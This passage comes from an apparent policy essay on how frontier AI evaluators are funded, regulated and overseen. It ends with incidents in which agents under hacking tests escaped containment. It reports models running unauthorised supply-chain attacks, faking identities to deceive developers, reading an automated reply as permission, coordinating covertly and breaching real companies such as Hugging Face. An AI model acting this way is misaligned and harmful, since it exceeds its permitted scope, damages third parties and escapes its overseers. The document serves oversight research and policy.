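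A month later UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for a result of 3 in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could therefore be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower at all is better evidence of improvement, because neither Mythos Preview nor any other model had done so before.

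These posts showed that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it was given access and told to do so. They also explained that the result might not carry over to a well-defended company, because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the model's results were still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so an attacker with more money to spend on computing might get more out of it.

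The institute's posts give readers more information than a developer's system card usually does, because the institute explained the design of its tests and used the same ones on several companies' models. But the posts covered only hacking, not how Mythos Preview behaved in Anthropic's own work.

### GPT-6 Astra

In its September evaluation, the institute gave GPT-6 Astra a hacking exercise in a simulation that included an imitation of the internet. It tested whether the model would, without being told to, go beyond the systems it had permission to attack and tamper with software that other people rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack.

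Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. In some runs Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The institute tested the model with its cyber classifiers off, and no real system was involved.

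The 29.2% figure needs careful interpretation because Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval. This may not always have been a misunderstanding, since in some cases Astra noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Ambiguous instructions also can't explain every attack, because Astra still occasionally completed one outside the permitted scope after the institute rewrote its instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

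The institute said its main uncertainty was whether signs of a simulation had changed Astra's behavior. Such signs might lead a model to attack more freely, as if nothing were real, or to behave better, as if it were being tested. After reading the transcripts and looking at earlier incidents, the institute concluded only that it was "possible" the model would try the same thing outside a simulation.

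OpenAI included the institute's findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, when the release began, but not in its launch announcement, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The institute published its own post 25 days later, on September 28. It could not make OpenAI delay the release while people considered the results. OpenAI says in its defence that the product on sale includes the safeguards that the institute had switched off, and the institute agrees that they are designed to block this behaviour.

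### Is it more independent?

In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute wrote that third-party evaluations often have legitimacy because of their independence and "absence of conflicts of interest". The institute has a strong claim to being free of financial conflicts. It would not lose a fee over an unfavourable report about Astra, and its budget does not depend on winning the next contract from OpenAI. It also has no shares to sell and no donors with stakes in Anthropic.

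Anthropic and OpenAI are among the backers of the institute's Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund. The money goes to outside researchers, so it does not pay the people who test models. It still gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and an official who runs the fund might be uncomfortable with a harsh report about one of its backers. The institute has also published joint research with Anthropic. METR does joint work with Anthropic too, so public funding has not removed this kind of tie.

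The institute's bigger weakness is that, like METR, it cannot evaluate an unreleased model without the developer's approval. It can probably be tougher than METR, because a developer that shut out the British government would risk trouble with a country where it sells its products. The institute can also test the public version even if the developer disliked its last report. But a developer could quietly reduce access, by allowing one week of testing instead of three or by providing a model with safeguards instead of one without them, and that would be much harder to criticise than a refusal.

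The institute is also linked to AI companies through its staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute needs such people for the same reason METR does. Civil service rules can delay a departing official's move to a company or attach conditions to it, which is more than AEF-1 requires of private evaluators. Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

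#### The government's other interests

Unlike private evaluators, the institute answers to a minister who is also trying to attract AI companies. The British government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered both possible investment in British data centres and sharing technical information with the institute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the government has focused on the growth benefits of AI, although it has taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security.

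Nothing public shows that a minister has softened a finding to please an investor, and the Astra results suggest that this hasn't happened. Ministers have more influence over what the institute studies and when people hear about it. The clearest example is the 2025 decision to leave out bias. The Joint Committee has since reported that AI threatens people's rights to equality and non-discrimination, a threat that is now largely outside the institute's remit.

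Ministers can also want frightening results. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read from the institute's letter in Parliament to support his call for international rules on AI, and had it published the same afternoon. The warning may well be right. But a prime minister who can ask for a helpful letter may also be able to discourage an unwelcome one, and an institute that wants more Treasury funding benefits when ministers are worried.

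The institute is more independent of developers than an evaluator they pay, and somewhat more independent than one they invite without paying. It is less independent of politics than METR or Apollo. Their biases differ enough that the two kinds of evaluator are good checks on each other, but they are not entirely separate because the institute helps fund METR.

### The American centre

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department at about the same time as Britain. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary, as the British ones are.

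The two bodies have since diverged. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American body receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

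The American institute is so small that it has to find expertise elsewhere. In February 2025 it chose Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, as its first outside evaluator. Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive to run Meta's AI work. A government that contracts out its testing can therefore acquire a conflict of interest after signing the contract. The British institute also works with outside firms, including Irregular, but it has more than 100 technical staff, so it can do more of the work itself.

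| | UK institute | US centre | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | £66 million from taxpayers | About $10 million from taxpayers | Donations and a small EU contract |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who can redirect its work | British ministers | The president and commerce secretary | Its own leaders, and to some extent its donors |

The American centre is also more exposed to politics. It began under President Biden, and President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses the centre, told Axios in September 2026 that "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later a Pentagon official said that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal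 blog, reports both remarks. An evaluator whose boss trusts companies for doing what the government asks will find it hard to persuade people that it judges their models only on the evidence, even if it does.

Joint work can make findings more credible. In July 2026 the British and American bodies published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. That result was convenient for the US administration, which wants to beat China at AI. It is easier to believe because British testers also endorsed it, although Britain is a close American ally and not neutral.

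### Proposals for legal powers

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Two years later, neither has happened. Binding agreements would have made the institute less dependent on developers, and arm's-length status would have made it less dependent on ministers.

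Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights said in September that many regulators dealt with parts of AI but no single body coordinated them. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a statutory power to access models. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament.

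Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks and pause dangerous work, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Under this division, engineers at a developer may speak more openly to the institute's researchers, who cannot fine their employer. The institute also gets early checkpoints and access to internal monitors partly because companies see it as a partner. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The drawback is that Britain would need either two groups of scarce experts or a regulator that relied heavily on the institute. A sensible compromise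 would let the regulator order a developer to give the institute access to a model, so that the institute could stay a research body without depending on companies' goodwill.

Most frontier developers are American, so Britain would have to enforce a British law mainly through their British offices and customers. A company could respond by delaying the British release of its newest model. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would find the law harder to avoid. The EU already has legal powers over general-purpose models, so the idea would not be new to developers.

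The government has not committed to the committee's bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised on October 12 to "legislate wherever necessary" but said he would not rely on law alone. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He used the example to argue that the state needs expertise as well as laws. The 1833 Act also gave the inspectors the right to enter factories without the owner's consent, a right the institute's staff still do not have at AI companies.

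Burnham's speech on November 30 was stronger in tone than in legal effect. One of its four principles was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the companies would accept this when Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading labs, including Anthropic, and that people there had said intervention was needed.

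For now the government is relying on persuasion. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and is offering them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation, but companies can turn the offer down. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027.

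## Who oversees the evaluators?

Private evaluators answer only to their boards, their donors and the developers that give them access, whereas Britain's institute answers to a minister. No American public body is responsible for detecting careless work by a private evaluator at a frontier developer. The evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, but it is voluntary.

Lawmakers have started to fill this gap, but the two main American efforts are poorly matched. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028 but will not supervise the auditors, while California will supervise auditors from 2029 without requiring developers to hire one. New York does neither. The European Union can appoint its own experts to examine a model, and otherwise relies on a voluntary code.

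### California

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 sets up a public register, and SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors who can show expertise in AI risk.

#### The register

From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

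That definition may leave out much of what evaluators do. A test of whether a model can hack does not obviously assess compliance with any law. But California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An evaluator who checks whether a developer followed its framework would probably have to register, and METR could do both that work and hacking tests in one visit.

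Registering is easy. An auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications, describes its services in up to 500 words, and files a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses. It must assign people with the right skills to each audit, but the agency does not test those skills before issuing a registration number. The agency must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

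The conflict rules are more demanding:

- An auditor cannot take a job if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count.
- It cannot audit its own work.
- Nobody on the audit team can seek, negotiate or accept employment with the client during the audit.
- The auditor cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

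The third rule closes a gap in the AEF-1 checklist. It would have kept the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic off the assessment of Anthropic, if that assessment had been a covered audit. An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. Without that ban, an auditor can apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, and may let that prospect influence the report. But researchers might avoid evaluation work if the ban shut them out of the few companies that build frontier models.

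Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may then investigate. After giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The bill sets no fine, but removal would end an auditor's covered work in California.

The weakness is that the agency waits for complaints and has no duty to pick audits and check them itself, the way engineers in Gujarat checked pollution readings. The audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it, so people who might complain will often never see it. The client has little reason to complain about a lenient audit. That leaves the auditor's own staff to complain, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report their employer.

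#### Designated organisations

Under SB 813, the same agency must write criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their qualifications and submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess an AI system's risks, employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. Designated organizations can accept market-rate fees from that company, but not fees that depend on the findings. The enacted text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

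The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation on grounds including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. Each designated organisation will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes to its governance or funding.

One criterion, that a designated organisation should have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, could cause problems. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI supplied free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. On a strict reading, an investigator that needs the computing power and software of the company it is investigating is operationally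 dependent on it. But that reading would also exclude nearly everyone who tests unreleased models, because only the developer can supply them. The agency will probably adopt a looser reading, and it should say publicly how much dependence it will allow.

The agency must also set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help with the standards. The engineers know which tests are worthless, but they will also help write the rules for the people who inspect their companies.

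SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit. Designation will therefore matter only if customers, insurers or courts come to value it, or if a later law requires audits.

### Illinois

Illinois was the third state to pass a comprehensive law on frontier AI safety. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls Illinois's mandatory independent audit the most notable difference from the California and New York laws.

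The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 1, 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

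The audit therefore shares some of the weakness of the auditor clause in the White House Accord, because the developer writes much of what the auditor checks. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including risks from internal use, but lets the developer decide how cautious to be about each.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A firm with no such expert on its permanent staff could qualify by having hired one on contract. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

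The Act does not define "financial interest". If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire clearly could not audit Anthropic, but it could audit OpenAI because the rule covers only the two parties to the contract. Accenture's position is less clear. It has no known stake in Anthropic, but it makes money by helping clients use Claude, and a court might or might not call that a financial interest in Anthropic.

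The audit report must list the people who worked on it, any conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw. A lead auditor must sign it. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. The Attorney General may therefore have to judge an audit without seeing the evidence for it.

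A developer that fails to have an independent audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act sets no penalty for auditors, creates no register of them, and assigns no agency to review their work. Its ban on financial ties applies to the developer's hiring decision, so if an auditor conceals a conflict of interest, the state's case under the Act is against the developer. Ordinary laws on fraud and breach of contract still apply to the auditor.

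Checking an audit afterwards could also be hard, because the Act lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and forbid them to copy, keep or remove materials. California's register, by contrast, will require auditors to keep the documents needed to support their results for at least ten years. There are good reasons for both rules, and a sensible compromise would be for the developer to store the auditor's working papers under seal on its own premises, where an official could read them later.

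### New York

The final version of the RAISE Act does not require an outside audit, although earlier drafts did, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and the amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

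The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* retains two disclosure rules. A large developer must describe in its framework how it handles the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could apparently write that none were involved and still comply. The Act has no qualification or conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators and no penalties for them. The developer decides whether to use evaluators and appoints them itself.

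The Act could still make some voluntary promises enforceable. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for repeat violations. If the framework promised outside testing of every major model, skipping a test could be a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

### The European Union

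The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025.

#### The Code's rules and exceptions

Developers that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security must use independent outside evaluators in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are evaluating, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. Under the Code, evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer for their finances, operations or management, and if the developer does not control their conclusions.

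A developer need not use outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been fully assessed. The second is when the developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

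The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators. It is also easy to abuse, because the developer sets the fee, the schedule and the terms on publication, and few evaluators will apply if these are unattractive. As a safeguard, the developer must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, why it used no outside evaluator or why it chose the one it did. The AI Office could reject a poor explanation if it has enough staff to identify it.

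The Code has no licence for evaluators and no penalty for bad ones. The developer appoints them and initially decides whether they qualify.

#### Article 92

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself to judge compliance when the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

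The experts must have relevant expertise, be able to work accurately and objectively, and be independent of every AI provider. That last condition is stricter than the Illinois one, because an expert with a stake in OpenAI would be unsuitable to evaluate Anthropic. The Commission may draw on the Act's scientific panel, whose members publicly declare their interests. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, presumably to that panel.

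The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since August 2026. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Article 92 is the only one of these arrangements in which someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. But the AI Office will use it for particular investigations, so it cannot replace routine testing.

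| Rules | Must the developer use an outsider? | Who chooses the outsider? | What can happen to a careless one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Developer | Loss of registration or designation, referral to the Attorney General |
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | No penalty in the Act |
| New York | No | Developer | No penalty in the Act |
| EU Code | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | Developer | No penalty in the Code |
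| EU Article 92 | Only if the AI Office opens an evaluation | European Commission | The Commission can stop using that expert |

### How other fields check their checkers

Most industries that rely on outside testing use accreditation, in which a recognised body checks that a testing organisation is competent to do particular tests. Britain has one national accreditation body, UKAS, while the United States has several. Accreditation covers only the tests named in it, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water might not be accredited to test for bacteria.

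Two international standards matter most here. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to show that their methods are valid, estimate the uncertainty in their results, and keep records good enough for someone else to repeat the work. Laboratories also compare results with one another, often by testing the same sample without knowing the right answer. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, such as firms that examine lifts and boilers, whose work depends more on professional judgement. Its 2012 edition distinguishes inspectors who are independent of everyone with an interest in the item inspected from those who belong to a company that makes or uses it. Accreditors return regularly to observe the work and can suspend or withdraw accreditation.

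Testing whether a model can design a pathogen resembles laboratory work, while an embedded evaluator's review of a developer's monitoring is closer to an inspection.

Financial auditors also have a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Accounting firms must register with the board before they can audit companies listed in the United States. Its staff inspect the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, choosing particular audits and reading the working papers. The board can fine a firm, bar an individual, or revoke a registration. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors know that the board may examine their work.

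PCAOB staff concluded that in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the figure overstates how common the problem is. Even so, auditors have a century of practice and detailed rules. AI evaluators have neither, so it would be surprising if they did better without oversight.

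A variation on the earlier invented example shows why it matters that the overseer actively checks evaluators' work. An evaluator expects $18 million in future fees and can save $500,000 by skipping some tests. If doing so carries a 5% chance of losing its licence and all those fees, the expected cost is 0.05 × $18 million = $900,000, which is more than it would save. If the overseer relies on complaints and the chance is only 1%, the expected cost falls to $180,000, and skipping the tests becomes profitable. A $1 million fine would barely help, since even at a 5% chance it adds only $50,000 to the expected cost.

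An inspectorate can also be corrupted. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because its staff had altered past audit work after obtaining confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came from people KPMG had hired from the PCAOB. An AI inspectorate would recruit from an even smaller group of people than the PCAOB does.

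#### What exists for AI

Firms can already be accredited for one kind of AI assessment, certifying that a company's management of AI meets the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. A separate standard, published in 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers. A certificate shows that a company has orderly procedures for managing AI, but not that anyone has tested whether a model will attack a computer network. In the EU, government-designated bodies assess some high-risk AI products, but not general-purpose models.

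No accreditation body appears to offer a scheme for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities or for judging whether a developer could lose control of its agents. AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US public companies. California's agency will have the power to remove auditors but will have no programme for inspecting them.

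The laboratories' blind comparisons may be the easiest tool to copy. An organiser could train a hidden goal into a model, give copies to several evaluators and see which of them find it. Anthropic researchers ran a similar exercise with four teams in 2025. Three found the hidden goal, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Such an exercise tests whether evaluators can find a known problem, without requiring agreement on the right method. It would reveal less about their ability to find problems that nobody knows how to plant.

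### Objections to supervising evaluators

#### The methods are too immature

Industry groups object that lawmakers are writing rules for a profession that is not yet established. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that the audit system Illinois requires does not yet exist, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. Auditors have no standard method, recognised credentials or agreement on what counts as evidence. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint about AB 1405 at a July 2025 hearing, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

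The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but none exist yet for frontier AI.

Accreditation could make matters worse by entrenching today's methods. Suppose that in 2027 an accreditor approves an evaluator's test for deception, and by 2028 models have learned to recognise that test. The evaluator could keep using it and keep its certificate, while a rival with a better test waits months for approval.

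This is a strong argument against accrediting particular tests now, but a much weaker one against rules on auditors' conduct. Even if its methods are immature, an auditor can disclose its conflicts of interest, keep records and admit what it could not examine. AB 1405 mostly sets rules of conduct, and it requires auditors to follow industry standards only where suitable ones exist. The objection applies more to SB 813 because applicants must submit their methods, although the agency must regularly review its criteria.

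#### The rules will favour large consultancies

A large firm can spread the cost of compliance over thousands of clients, while a nonprofit with 40 researchers has to take some of them away from research. A state agency estimated that running the scheme in the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors split the estimated cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, though the final scheme may cost less and the agency could charge less than the full cost.

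AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids making them answer to two overseers on the same matters. It also gives them an advantage over METR or Apollo, although an accountant's licence does not show that its holder can tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning.

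Accountants, however, already face inspection and can lose their livelihoods, unlike most AI evaluators. Strict conflict rules also tend to hurt consultancies more than nonprofits. Consultancies will most likely take the compliance audits and subcontract the technical work to specialists. That could work well, as long as the specialists can publish their disagreements with the firm that signs the report.

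#### An audit will shield developers from lawsuits

The worry is that a developer will buy an audit, cause serious harm, and then cite the audit in court. An early draft of SB 813 gave this worry a solid basis. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that in lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. Plaintiffs could have rebutted the presumption, but most of the evidence they needed would have been inside the company.

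Legislators dropped this. Under the final law, a developer's audit that met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The developer can still tell a jury that it hired a respected auditor, and the injured person can reply that the audit was narrow or that the company ignored a fault the auditor found.

The final version seems about right. Careful companies would have less reason to pay for a voluntary audit if it didn't help them in court, but if it gave developers immunity, they would look for the most lenient auditor that qualified.

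### Protecting evaluators

These laws contain few protections for good evaluators, though penalties for bad ones are fairly common. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can sue the evaluator or close the accounts it needs for its tests.

The danger is greatest for researchers who have no contract with the developer and test public models through ordinary accounts. Terms of use commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, but researchers must try to bypass them to find out whether they work. Automated systems may also suspend researchers' accounts because tests for misuse resemble real misuse. American anti-hacking law lets companies sue people who access their computers without authorisation. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers research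 on bias or deception.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that developers promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows agreed rules on disclosure, and not to close their accounts for it. They called these promises safe harbours. The promise about accounts matters more from day to day, because a researcher can lose access in seconds and may have no one to appeal to.

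Evaluators under contract have permission to test, but the developer can still accuse them of breaking a confidentiality clause. A lawsuit from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could ruin a small nonprofit even if the nonprofit won.

The American laws give outside evaluators little protection. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of safety incidents and report a serious danger. This appears to cover only the developer's own employees, so an embedded evaluator employed by METR could not rely on it. AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff from the auditor, but not the auditor from its client. SB 813 contains no protection against retaliation. New York's Act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, possibly an outside evaluator whose test went wrong, was responsible for a catastrophe.

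The EU Code offers evaluators the most access and protection. Developers that sign it must give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings. Technical retaliation would include closing an evaluator's account.

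The promise applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and if they follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. These conditions address the usual objection to safe harbours, that criminals would claim to be researchers. In return, the developer normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, compared with ten weeks for the summary of the OpenAI pilot.

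The Code's protection still depends on the developer granting the evaluator access. The developer publishes the criteria for access and judges the applications, so it could reject an evaluator that criticized it last year, without suing the evaluator or closing its account.

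## When tests went wrong in 2026, who stopped them?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems and tried to trick real people. The testers had the power to end these tests at any time, but in most cases they did not know anything was wrong.

All of the tests measured hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had switched off safeguards that are present in the versions customers use, so the safety of people outside the tests depended mostly on how well each test was contained.

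Three of the five cases below involve Irregular, a security firm based in Tel Aviv that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, in an environment Irregular built | Irregular | Irregular | The institute |
| Who had to contain it | OpenAI | Unclear between Anthropic and Irregular | Contract terms not public | Contract terms not public | The institute |
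| When harm began | July 11 | January in one case, April or later in three | May | Unclear | July 25 |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a later review | Not public | Unclear | The institute's security team |
| Who halted it | Hugging Face cut off access, then OpenAI stopped the tests | No person. One model stopped itself | The model, according to Google | Unclear | The institute |
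| How long that took | 2 days for Hugging Face, about 9 for OpenAI | Nobody intervened in runs of 10 to 34 hours | Not public | Unclear | Up to 3 days |
| Who was told | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 | For the first three cases, Irregular and the victims from July 27, the public on July 30 | The victims and the authorities. The public learned from the press | The public, in August | GitHub and others affected, then the public on August 4 |

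### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test and maintained its sealed environment, so it clearly could have stopped the test. It had several chances to do so before anyone attacked Hugging Face.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages through a shared internal service, and some got onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around May 26. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

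The agents carried on until the shared service failed on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials, tightened its controls and resumed hacking tests on July 7. By July 8 agents were on the internet again, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for answers to the test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood in early July that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

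Hugging Face stopped the attack itself by cutting off access on July 13, according to the blogger Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the break-in and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

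OpenAI discovered its part in the attack somewhat by luck, and might have taken longer if the agents had left its own systems alone. On July 19 it received an alert, unrelated to Hugging Face, about agents attacking its infrastructure. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 the two companies worked out that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and blocked further runs. It shut down the family of models involved by July 23, except for one checkpoint that it missed until July 29.

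Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That is fair, but the June alert must have looked less serious at the time, because it concerned activity inside OpenAI's research network during a test in which agents were supposed to be hacking. An outside evaluator shown the same alert might also have let the test continue.

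A more avoidable mistake was running the test without the monitoring that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later ran its automated review system on some of the records and found that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic started the review on July 23, saw signs that models had reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

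Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site automatically removed it after about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

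The first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Neither had Anthropic or Irregular, so no person intervened while the tests were running.

The third model did stop once it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the test from different points in the record, the model usually continued the attack, and Anthropic concluded that the original outcome might have been lucky. A developer can't rely on a model to halt its own test if it does so only some of the time.

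In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely as the others, but it suggests that giving the model a working way to end the test and call a human would be an easy precaution.

### Google and Meta

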